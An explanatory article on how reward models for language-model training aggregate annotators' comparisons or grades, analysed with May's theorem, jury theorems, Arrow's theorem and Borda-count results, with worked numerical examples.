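# Grades or comparisons for reward models: what May's theorem allows when annotators rate responses

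## Reward models and two ways of asking annotators

A reward model learns from human judgments to give a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers use it to score all the responses a language model writes during training, instead of relying on people, because there are far more than anyone could read. Annotators, the people who supply the judgments, usually either compare two responses and say which is better or grade each response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5.

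Developers learn the reward from people because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognize acceptable behavior far more easily than they can describe it. The usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, starts from a language model that already follows instructions. Annotators judge some of its responses, and the developer fits a reward model to those judgments. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the assumptions behind this procedure, including that people's preferences can be measured as quantities and that a higher reward means better behavior.

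### Comparisons and grades

Suppose an annotator is judging two responses to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." Response A gives three plain sentences about air scattering blue light more than red. Response B is longer and more thorough, but uses the word "wavelength" without explaining it. In the comparison format, the annotator sees both and picks one, say A, though some interfaces also allow a tie. In the grade format, the annotator grades each response separately, perhaps giving A a 4 and B a 3.

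If an annotator grades response A 4 and response B 3, we can infer that they prefer A. We could infer the same from grades of 5 and 1 or of 2 and 1, so we can't tell from the preference alone whether both responses are excellent, both are poor, or one is much better than the other. But a comparison doesn't require annotators to decide what a 4 means, which they do very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts judge aesthetic quality in both formats, and their average grades ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. Some experts gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, while others did so as much as 81% of the time.

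Many projects use a format between grades and comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the most common technique as a comparison that also records the strength of the preference. On a five-point scale, the annotator can call either response "better" or "much better", or choose a tie. Scales with an even number of points, such as the eight-point scale in some early work, don't allow ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offers five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Such an answer is recorded as a single number, like a grade, but it compares the two responses and doesn't measure how good either one is. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which combines the two formats differently, annotators state a preference between two responses and also answer yes or no, for each one, on whether it leaks sensitive information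 or omits something the task needs.

### From judgments to a trained model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response has a reward, written r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to about 73% when A's reward is higher by 1 and about 95% when A's reward is higher by 3.

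Fitting the model means searching for the rewards that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the gap is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's, and the penalty is log(1 + e<sup>−gap</sup>). A gap of 2 gives a penalty of about 0.13, and a gap of −2 gives about 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences enter the formula, adding 10 to every reward would change no prediction, and a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

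The difference in reward between two responses also depends on how annotators split. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A to B and there is no other data, the best fit puts A's reward above B's by log(70/30), about 0.85, because the formula yields 70% at that gap. In practice, the reward model is a neural network that takes the prompt and response as input. Training on one pair affects its scores for others, and it can score responses that no annotator has seen.

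With grades, a developer can skip the Bradley-Terry model and train the reward model to predict the grade directly. Either way the result is a score for any response, and the last stage of training uses that score in the same manner. As Halpern and colleagues set it out, the algorithm looks for the language model, written π, that maximizes

$$\text{average reward} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{base}})$$

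The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the starting model, π<sub>base</sub>. Developers include it to keep the model from drifting too far. β sets how strongly training favors high rewards. If training found the exact maximum, the new model's probability for each response would be its starting probability multiplied by e<sup>βr</sup>, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one.

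This last step can magnify small differences. Suppose the starting model writes only A or B, with equal probability, and the gap is the 0.85 from the 70 to 30 split. With β at 1, the trained model writes A 70% of the time, matching the share of annotators who preferred it. With β at 5, it writes A more than 98% of the time, even though 30 annotators preferred B.

### What current datasets and pipelines collect

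According to Lambert, common practice is still to train reward models on comparisons and to keep any grades as additional information. Lambert also points out that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public collections of human judgments made for training models come from the HelpSteer series by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

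*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest of these, which contains 40,476 samples covering general questions, science, code and 13 natural languages other than English. Three to five annotators judged each sample. They chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no tie, or marked that neither response was valid. For an earlier collection, HelpSteer2, annotators gave grades. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that HelpSteer2's first release contained only the mean of five annotators' grades; the individual grades were released later.

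A few datasets have both grades and comparisons for the same prompts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 18,750 grades from 1 to 5 and 12,500 comparisons for responses to 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five annotators judged each item, which makes the dataset unusually good for studying disagreement.

Some pipelines that depend on comparisons also use grades. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on one of NVIDIA's language models, describes a reward model trained on HelpSteer3 and on votes from Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The reward model is itself a language model. Given two responses, it generates reasoning about their strengths and weaknesses, a grade from 1 to 5 for each, and a ranking from 1 to 6 for the pair. If the grades are equal, the ranking breaks the tie. For example,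 two responses with a grade of 3 and a ranking that slightly favors the first end up with 3.5 and 2.5. To save computation, the pipeline arranges 16 responses in a circle and compares each only with its neighbors, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. The reward for a response, before adjustments for length, is the average of its two grades. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same human data but compares every pair.

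NVIDIA's later models rely more on written criteria. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) can judge two responses by several stated principles, giving two grades and a ranking for each principle before an overall judgment. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds newly collected preference data and averages the scores across criteria to get the reward. At least one major pipeline therefore already averages grades routinely, but the grades come from one model scoring different criteria rather than from different people.

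Such a list of criteria is called a rubric. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on rewards that a program can check or that a grader assigns by rubric is now a standard stage. Human comparisons can still determine what goes into the rubric. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) found that general rubrics written by people predicted human preferences between research reports little better than chance. Rubrics written for each query by a model trained on human comparisons did substantially better.

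Developers also convert grades into comparisons. Lambert describes a simple method that pairs the response with the highest grade with a randomly chosen lower-graded one. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) lists several projects that started with numerical scores and chose to convert them into pairs, with better results in mathematical reasoning and in judging speech quality. An older experiment on Atari games found that neither format was consistently better. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) favors grades. Its team collected both grades and comparisons of generated images, and the reward model trained on grades led to images with finer detail and fewer flaws. The team attributes this to the extra information in a grade. But its evidence is a visual comparison of sample images, and the two reward models learned from separately collected data, so the format may not fully explain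 the difference.

### Annotators as voters

All of these pipelines have to handle disagreement among annotators. In the comparisons that Jiang and colleagues collected, the 25 annotators often split, and for some pairs they spread almost evenly over all the options. Part of this disagreement is noise. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs a second time, they preferred the same response in only 68% of cases. If noise were the only cause, a developer could collect more judgments and let the errors cancel. The standard interpretation of the Bradley-Terry model makes this assumption, treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting answers as imperfect measurements of one shared truth.

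Some disagreement among annotators does not average out. Parents may prefer the short explanation of the blue sky and science teachers the thorough one, and asking more parents and teachers would only measure the split more precisely. The reward model must still give each response a single score, so its training determines how much each person's judgment counts. Halpern and colleagues argue that this makes reward modeling a form of preference aggregation, which belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision.

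An aggregation rule here is any procedure that turns many annotators' judgments into one collective ordering or score. Developers may apply one without thinking of it as a vote. For each sample in HelpSteer3, for example, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed best, discarded the sample if those three were far apart, and otherwise took their average and rounded it. If five annotators answer −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, where negative numbers favor the first response, the rule keeps the first three and records −2, "Response 1 is better". The recorded score doesn't reflect the two annotators who favored the second response, one of them strongly. Agreement in the released data is very high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but the filtering accounts for some of that, as the team acknowledges.

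Other developers take a plain majority vote on each pair before training. Those who fit a Bradley-Terry model to every comparison are also using a voting rule, since under ideal conditions the model ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly drawn alternative.

The parallel with elections has limits, which Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, set out:

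| | Election | Reward modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A fixed set of voters | Annotators, who may not represent the users |
| What they judge | A short, fixed list of candidates | A small sample from endless possible responses |
| What each person sees | Usually every candidate | A few responses, often not the ones colleagues see |
| What comes out | A winner or a few winners | A score for any response, including unseen ones |

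So a theorem about voting does not automatically carry over to a trained reward model. It applies most directly when several annotators judge the same responses to the same prompt and a developer has to combine their judgments, because this is the case most like a vote.

When annotators simply compare two responses, May's theorem shows that majority rule is the only voting rule that meets a short list of fairness conditions. Grades make the choice of rule harder. Suppose three annotators grade the two explanations of the blue sky, giving A grades of 4, 4 and 1 and B grades of 3, 3 and 5. A wins a majority vote because two of the three annotators grade it higher, but B has the higher average, 3.67 against 3. A developer who collects grades has to choose between these results or find another rule. Can any rule combine grades and keep the guarantees of majority voting on pairs?

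## What majority rule guarantees between two responses

The best-known guarantees of majority voting come from May's theorem, which the mathematician Kenneth May proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). Majority rule also has advantages that don't depend on the theorem, and one well-known weakness.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose n annotators judge responses A and B. Each reports that A is better, that B is better, or that the two are equal. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, writes these reports as +1, −1 and 0. An aggregation rule, f, takes the whole list of reports, d<sub>1</sub> to d<sub>n</sub>, and returns +1 if A wins, −1 if B wins and 0 for a tie. If a annotators prefer A and b prefer B, majority rule is

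$$f(d_1,\dots,d_n)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } a>b\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } a=b\\ -1 & \text{if } a<b\end{cases}$$

Annotators who find the responses equal don't count for either side. If 40 of 100 annotators prefer A, 35 prefer B and 25 are indifferent, A wins although fewer than half of the annotators prefer it.

May required a rule to give a definite outcome, meaning exactly one result for every possible list of reports. The rule must also meet three conditions:

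- Anonymity: rearranging the reports among the annotators leaves the result unchanged.
- Neutrality: if every annotator's report flips, so that +1 becomes −1 and the reverse, the result flips too.
- Positive responsiveness: if A is tied or ahead and one annotator's report moves in A's favor while the others stay the same, A wins. The move can be from B to indifference, from indifference to A, or from B to A.

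By May's theorem, majority rule is the only rule that meets all of these requirements. It's easy to check that majority rule meets them. We can show that no other rule does by taking any rule that meets them and working out what it must do. The steps below follow the short proof in *Majority Judgment vs. Majority Rule* (Balinski and Laraki, 2017).

Anonymity means that the result depends only on the number of reports for A, for B and for indifference. Two lists with the same counts differ only in which annotator gave which report, so the rule must give them the same result.

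Equal counts must produce a tie. Suppose two annotators prefer A, two prefer B and one is indifferent, and the rule makes A the winner. If every annotator's report is flipped, B must win by neutrality. But the counts haven't changed, so A must still win. The rule can't give both results, so A can't have won. The same argument excludes a win for B.

If the indifferent annotator switches to A, positive responsiveness breaks the tie and makes A the winner by three votes to two. The same reasoning covers larger leads. If 60 annotators prefer A and 40 prefer B, making 20 of A's supporters indifferent would produce a tie at 40 each. When those 20 switch back one at a time, the first switch makes A the winner and each later one keeps A ahead. By neutrality, B wins whenever B has more votes. The rule therefore agrees with majority rule on every possible list.

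The theorem holds whether or not annotators can call a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states it for ballots on which everyone must choose a side, as HelpSteer3's annotators had to.

### What happens without one of the conditions

Each requirement is necessary, because dropping it would allow at least one other rule. Most of the examples below adapt Hansen's. In every example, three annotators prefer A and two prefer B, so A would win under majority rule.

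Without anonymity, a developer could give some annotators more weight. Suppose one of the two annotators who prefer B is senior, and her vote counts twice. The weighted vote is then tied three to three. Neutrality and positive responsiveness still hold, because the rule treats the two responses alike and any single change in a judgment breaks the tie.

Without neutrality, a rule can give every annotator the same influence and still treat one response as the default. Suppose B comes from the current model and A from a proposed replacement, and A needs more than twice as many votes as B to win. If A gets three votes and B gets two, B wins.

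Without positive responsiveness, a rule can set a high threshold for both responses. Suppose a response wins only if at least two-thirds of the annotators prefer it, which means four out of five. A three-to-two vote is then a tie, and so is a two-to-two vote with one annotator indifferent. The indifferent annotator can therefore switch to A without breaking the tie. This rule still satisfies weak monotonicity, because a judgment in A's favor never hurts A. A developer who discards every pair without a clear majority before training is applying much the same rule.

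Without the requirement of a definite outcome, a rule could follow the majority but declare both responses the winner when the votes are equal.

There can be good reasons to give up one of the conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the presumption of innocence, which makes acquittal the default in a criminal trial. A developer might similarly keep a cautious response about medication unless a large majority prefers a bolder one. The developer can use May's theorem to identify which condition this choice gives up, but the theorem doesn't prove that the choice is wrong. Anyone who finds all the conditions compelling has no alternative to majority rule.

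### The premise about ballots

All of this assumes that an annotator's report contains only a comparison. The rule f receives a list of +1s, −1s and 0s, so it can't use anything else the annotators think. Balinski and Laraki make this assumption an explicit axiom, before all the others. They also point out that May conceded in a footnote that "the realism of this condition" was open to question.

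The grades that three annotators gave the explanations of the blue sky show what the premise excludes. With grades of 4, 4 and 1 for A and 3, 3 and 5 for B, A won the majority vote but B had the higher average. Now suppose the third annotator changes the grades to 3 for A and 4 for B. Two annotators still prefer A and the third still prefers B, so no rule that receives only comparisons can respond to the change. But the averages are now 3.67 for A and 3.33 for B, so A also wins under score voting.

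Score voting can therefore give two different results for the same list of comparisons. May did not compare it with majority rule, so his theorem doesn't exclude it. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2004) extends May's theorem to votes among several options, but only in a "restricted informational environment", where the ballot collects a single vote from each person. A theorem of this type identifies the best rule for a given kind of ballot, but it doesn't establish which kind of ballot to use.

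### A checklist for other rules

Majority rule on pairs has several other properties that a developer might not want to lose. Together with May's conditions, they make a checklist for judging any rule that combines grades:

| Guarantee | What it means for two responses |
|---|---|
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which annotator gave which judgment |
| Neutrality | Swapping the names of the responses swaps the result |
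| Positive responsiveness | One changed judgment is enough to break a tie |
| Uniqueness | No other rule with a definite outcome meets the three conditions above |
| No gain from misreporting | An annotator who wants A to win can do no better than report A |
| Indifference to scale use | Strict and generous graders have the same influence |
| Accuracy in groups | If one response is correct, more annotators make the right result more likely, under certain assumptions |

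Because only majority rule meets May's conditions, a developer can't look at the judgments first and then choose among equally fair rules to get a convenient result. But this uniqueness holds only for a choice between two options. May suggested that a group could build up larger choices from its choices on pairs. As Hansen recounts, the economist Kenneth Arrow objected that this works only if the choices on pairs form a consistent order, and majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Arrow also noted that, with more than two options, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks.

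Majority rule guarantees that an annotator cannot gain by misreporting a preference between two responses. Suppose an annotator prefers A. Reporting indifference would reduce A's lead by one vote, and reporting B would reduce it by two. Neither could improve the result for A, whatever the other annotators report.

This property is also the basis of another argument for majority rule. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, require that voters can't gain by misreporting, even if they coordinate. They also require anonymity, neutrality, independence of other options, a definite winner, and that an option everyone prefers should win. When the possible preferences are limited enough for some rule to meet all these requirements, majority rule is the only one that does. The result covers choices among more than two options,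 but only when preferences are limited in this way.

The guarantee applies only to annotators who want their preferred response to win. A tired annotator may still click at random to finish sooner. The guarantee can also fail for people who care only about the group reaching the correct answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work in game theory on jurors of this kind. A juror's vote makes a difference only when the others are evenly split, and that split may itself be evidence about the defendant's guilt. A juror who takes this into account can sometimes help the group by voting against their own judgment.

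Indifference to scale use means that annotators can each stretch, compress or shift their grading scale in a different way without changing the result, as long as they keep the two responses in the same order. If one annotator gives response A a 5 and response B a 1, and another gives them a 4 and a 3, each counts as one vote for A. This matters because annotators use grading scales so differently. A rule that averages their grades has to assume something about what the gaps between grades mean, while majority rule ignores the size of those gaps.

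### Why a majority is often right

Accuracy can be a reason to follow a majority, as well as fairness. Sometimes one response is better, for example because it gives the correct dose of a medicine and the other doesn't. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave a way to work out how often a majority, here of annotators, will pick the correct one. His result is now called the Condorcet jury theorem.

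The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives a result for annotators who each have the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct response, and who are right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows, counting only odd-sized groups to avoid ties, and approaches certainty.

Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time. With three annotators, the majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

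$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

A majority vote is therefore right about 78% of the time with three annotators, 84% with five, and 98% with 25. If the two responses are equally likely to be the correct one before anyone votes, no other way of combining the votes does better under these assumptions.

When annotators are usually wrong, the same arithmetic makes their majority vote less accurate as the group grows. If a fluent but false answer fools most people, so that each annotator is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote of three annotators is right about 35% of the time, and that of 25 annotators only about 15%.

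Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy, and having annotators work alone does not guarantee it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Annotators read the same two responses and usually follow the same instructions, so a misleading passage or a badly worded guideline will affect many of them at once.

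Suppose instead that four pairs in every five are straightforward, and each annotator judges them correctly 80% of the time. The fifth pair contains a persuasive error, and each annotator judges it correctly only 30% of the time. An annotator is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of 25 is right on only about 80% of the pairs instead of 98%. The majority is almost always right about the straightforward pairs and almost always wrong about the rest, so hiring more annotators wouldn't raise the figure. For this reason, the encyclopedia's entry rejects the conclusion that very large groups become infallible, while defending the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better.

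The jury theorem also applies only when a correct answer exists. Balinski and Laraki argue that most votes between two options don't have one, because people want different things and each of their opinions is legitimate. The same is true of many pairs of responses. When parents and science teachers disagree about which response about the blue sky is better, the majority shows only which group supplied more annotators. The theorem is a good reason to trust majorities on facts, arithmetic or whether a program works, but a much weaker reason to trust them on tone or style.

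### Lukewarm majorities and intense minorities

Majority rule ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators slightly prefer response A because it reads more smoothly, and 49 strongly prefer B because they think A's advice could injure someone. Majority rule selects A. The political scientist Robert Dahl raised this objection in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). In a passage that Balinski and Laraki quote, Dahl wrote that theorists had avoided a crucial problem by making "'most preferred' equivalent to 'preferred by most'". He asked whether any rule could stop an apathetic majority from overriding a minority that cares much more.

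Balinski and Laraki show how large the conflict can be, using a poll from the 2012 French presidential election. Voters graded the candidates on a seven-step scale from "Outstanding" to "To Reject". Balinski and Laraki kept the number of each grade that François Hollande and Nicolas Sarkozy received, but rearranged which voters gave them. In their arrangement, almost 60% of voters prefer Sarkozy, but only by one or two steps. About 26% prefer Hollande, most of them by three steps or more, and the rest reject both. Sarkozy easily wins the majority vote, but if "Outstanding" is worth 6 points and "To Reject" 0, Hollande has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.5.

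The arrangement is hypothetical. Hollande won by a narrow majority in both the real poll and the election. But the example shows that a candidate with clearly worse grades can win by a landslide, and that comparisons alone would not reveal that the winner's grades were worse.

One defense of majority rule is that it works well when people have about the same amount at stake. Suppose each person gains equally from getting their preferred option and is equally likely, beforehand, to prefer either one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority rule then gives everyone the best possible chance of getting what they want. It also leaves the fewest people on the losing side. The defense weakens when the stakes differ. The encyclopedia describes work by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showing that weighting each vote by that person's stake then produces the greatest total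 benefit. If three people would each gain 1 unit from A and two would each gain 4 units from B, majority rule picks A for a total of 3, while the weighted vote picks B for a total of 8.

To use those weights, however, someone has to know the stakes. An annotator who says "much better" may care more than one who says "slightly better", or may just use stronger words. If stronger words earned more influence, annotators would also have a reason to exaggerate. Giving each annotator one equal vote avoids both problems. Also, if annotators take part as equals, none of them should get extra influence for being more certain or passionate. This argument seems most convincing when the disagreement is about taste or values.

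It seems less convincing when the strength of a judgment reflects knowledge. One of the 49 annotators who objected to the dangerous advice might be a doctor who recognized a harmful dose. Annotators also judge on behalf of users, who may have far more at stake than the annotators do. In such cases, majority rule discards useful evidence along with differences in how people express themselves.

Dahl didn't propose a voting rule that would solve the problem, but he thought intensity could be measured roughly, on an ordered scale based on people's own statements of how they feel. A grade from 1 to 5 is such a scale, but it records how good an annotator thinks a response is, so we have to infer the strength of a preference from the gap between two grades.

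## Checking whether training on comparisons keeps the guarantees

May's theorem describes a vote on one pair of responses. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs at once and has to give every response a score, which loses some of the guarantees of majority rule. A fair evaluation should therefore compare grades with the guarantees that remain after training on comparisons, which are fewer than those in the theorem.

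### One pair with many annotators

Suppose that a annotators prefer response A, b prefer response B, and the data contain no other comparisons. In the best Bradley-Terry fit, A's reward minus B's is log(a/b), as in the 70-to-30 vote earlier. This difference is positive if A has more votes, negative if B has more, and zero if they tie. So on a single pair, the response with the higher reward is always the majority's choice, and the fit meets all of May's conditions.

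May's theorem concerns only which response wins, but the last stage of training also uses the size of the gap between their rewards. A vote of 51 to 49 gives a gap of 0.04, and a vote of 99 to 1 gives a gap of 4.6. If the vote is unanimous, the training loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty on large rewards (regularization).

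### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

With a third response, majority preferences can form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, which was Arrow's objection to May. Suppose one annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores can agree with all three majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward.

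A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by a majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that if there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. A cycle can also exist when there is a Condorcet winner, because the responses it beats can form a cycle among themselves.

In 1951, Arrow proved that this kind of trouble extends beyond majority rule. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking and also meet three modest conditions. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. The order of A and B must not depend on how people rank a third option. And no single person's ranking may always decide the result. Any method of training a reward model on rankings must violate at least one of these conditions, and the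 Bradley-Terry model violates the second, independence of other options.

### Why Bradley-Terry training ranks by Borda score

A Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda score, their share of wins against randomly drawn alternatives, under three ideal conditions. The model can give each response any reward independently of the others, the developer draws both responses in each pair at random from the same pool, and there are enough comparisons to show the true share of annotators who prefer each response in a pair.

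The proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out, looks at one response, y. At the best fit, a slight change in y's reward can't lower the total penalty, so the slope of the penalty with respect to that reward is zero. The slope is the model's predicted chance that y wins minus y's actual share of the votes, averaged over its opponents, z. Setting it to zero gives

$$\text{average over } z \text{ of } \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} \;=\; \text{Borda}(y)$$

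The left side increases with r(y), because a higher reward raises y's predicted chance of beating each opponent. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found this equation in 1929 while working out how to rank players from tournament results.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a version with regularization, which adds another term that rises with r(y) and so leaves the order unchanged. They also point out that the result doesn't depend on why the comparisons conflict. If a developer trains a reward model on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without labeling which is which, conflicts between the two criteria are also resolved by Borda score.

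Borda scores can overrule a majority. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The votes are:

| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| B | 2 of 5 | – | 5 of 5 | 0.7 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – | 0.2 |

A beats both of the others by three votes to two, but B has the highest Borda score. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best fit puts B's reward about 0.31 above A's. It predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do. If a language model starts by writing the three responses equally often and β is 5, it will write B about 82% of the time after training. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with colors in place of responses, to argue that this poorly reflects what the group wants.

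Without C, the only comparisons would be the three-to-two vote for A over B, and A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's. Adding C reverses this order, even though nobody changes their mind about A and B or thinks C is better than B.

One argument for B is that every annotator ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broad acceptability over narrow majorities, which might be what a developer wants from a chatbot with millions of users. They also report the standard criticism that it can favor bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. But the argument for compromise is weaker when the other responses in the pool are there by chance. B leads because all five annotators prefer it to C, and C may be in the pool only because the language model happened to produce it.

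Majority rule's protection against misreporting also disappears. If the three annotators who prefer A pretend to rank the responses A, C, B, then B loses to C and its Borda score drops to 0.4. A's score stays at 0.6, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude more generally that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences when developers train a reward model on them.

### Near-duplicate responses

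Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways, so a pool of sampled responses usually contains near-duplicates. A response's Borda score depends on the other responses in the pool, so the number of near-duplicates can determine which response wins.

Suppose 35 of 100 annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another 25 rank them A, C, B, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. A has a Borda score of 0.6 and B has 0.575, so A is first. Now suppose we add a paraphrase of C that annotators treat exactly like the original. B beats C by 75 votes to 25, so having a second copy to beat raises B's score to about 0.63. A's score stays at 0.6, so B is now first, even though the annotators' opinions about the three original responses haven't changed.

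Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang, which weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses is closer to it than to any other response in the pool. C and its paraphrase would then share roughly the weight that C had alone, and A would stay first. The guarantee assumes that preferences change gradually between similar responses. It also depends on how the developer measures similarity. Using a measure that treats a correct dose and an incorrect dose as near-duplicates would be worse than not weighting the responses at all.

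### Taking a majority vote first

When developers reduce the votes on each pair to one majority label before training, the Borda proof still applies, but a response's share of the labels becomes the share of pairwise majorities it wins. The Copeland rule ranks responses by this share. In the example with five annotators, A wins two majority votes, B wins one and C wins none, so the order is A, B, C.

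Whenever the pairwise majorities form a consistent order, the Copeland rule reproduces it. This gives developers a simple way to make training respect majority rule, at least when each response's reward can be set independently. The drawback is that a 51-to-49 vote and a unanimous one produce the same label, so the reward gap no longer reflects the size of the majority.

Arrow's theorem also applies to the Copeland rule. In the cycle above, each response wins one majority vote, so all three tie. If C is removed, A beats B. The order of A and B still depends on whether C is present, but now only when there is a cycle.

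### When everyone agrees and the reward model doesn't

Real reward models can't set each response's reward independently, because they compute every reward from features of the response using the same parameters. As a result, a reward model can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first.

The simplest reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose three annotators rank three responses, and the features are detail and accuracy, measured relative to response C. Two annotators value detail and accuracy equally, and the third cares only about brevity.

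| Response | Detail | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the third ranks them C, B, A, so the annotators split two to one on every pair. In the best fit, the rewards rise in equal steps from C to B to A. Detail also rises in equal steps in that order, so detail alone can produce these rewards. The fit gives detail a weight of about 0.47 and accuracy a weight of zero.

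A new response, D, has a detail of −1 and an accuracy of 2. The two annotators who value both features prefer D to C, because the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of detail. The third also prefers D, because it is shorter. But the reward model scores D at −0.47 and C at 0.

Nobody compared C with D in this example, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that collecting the missing comparison isn't always enough. They start from the same three responses and add a near-copy of each, including a near-copy of C that every annotator likes slightly better than C. Because the two have almost the same features, the comparison between them has almost no effect on the weights, and the fit still ranks C above its near-copy. Their theorem covers the Bradley-Terry penalty and a wide range of others. Such a fit can also fail to reproduce a consistent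 majority order, even when the features allow it. Taking a majority vote first doesn't solve the problem, because any rule of this linear type that uses only the majorities must sometimes reverse a unanimous preference.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the failure persists with more flexible reward models, whether the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree in the features or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and limits on its parameters. In each case, three annotators and two features are enough to produce the failure. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

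Their explanation is that large weights would incur heavy penalties on comparisons where annotators are split, so the fit keeps the weights small overall and puts them where they reduce the penalty most. This favors kinds of comparison that are common in the data and pairs whose features differ a lot. A unanimous preference between two similar responses may have almost no effect on the weights.

These are worst cases, built to make a particular reward model fail, and it takes more responses to make a more flexible model fail. Unanimity is also rare among many annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response that is better on all three should get a higher reward.

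Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often the problem occurs with real rankings. Each person in a group of five ranked the same four statements, written by a language model on a debate topic. In each trial, the researchers took 500 groups, converted each of the 2,000 statements into 768 features with a standard language tool, and fitted a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry penalty. The fit reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the other majority preferences.

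Nasipuri and colleagues also fitted a linear reward with a method that directly penalizes such reversals. This reward reversed only 0.44% of the unanimous preferences and 1.72% of the others. Both rewards used the same features, so most of the reversals must come from how Bradley-Terry training uses those features. These figures describe the pairs used for fitting, so they don't show which reward would do better on new responses. A full reward model also adjusts its features during training, so its rate of reversals could be quite different.

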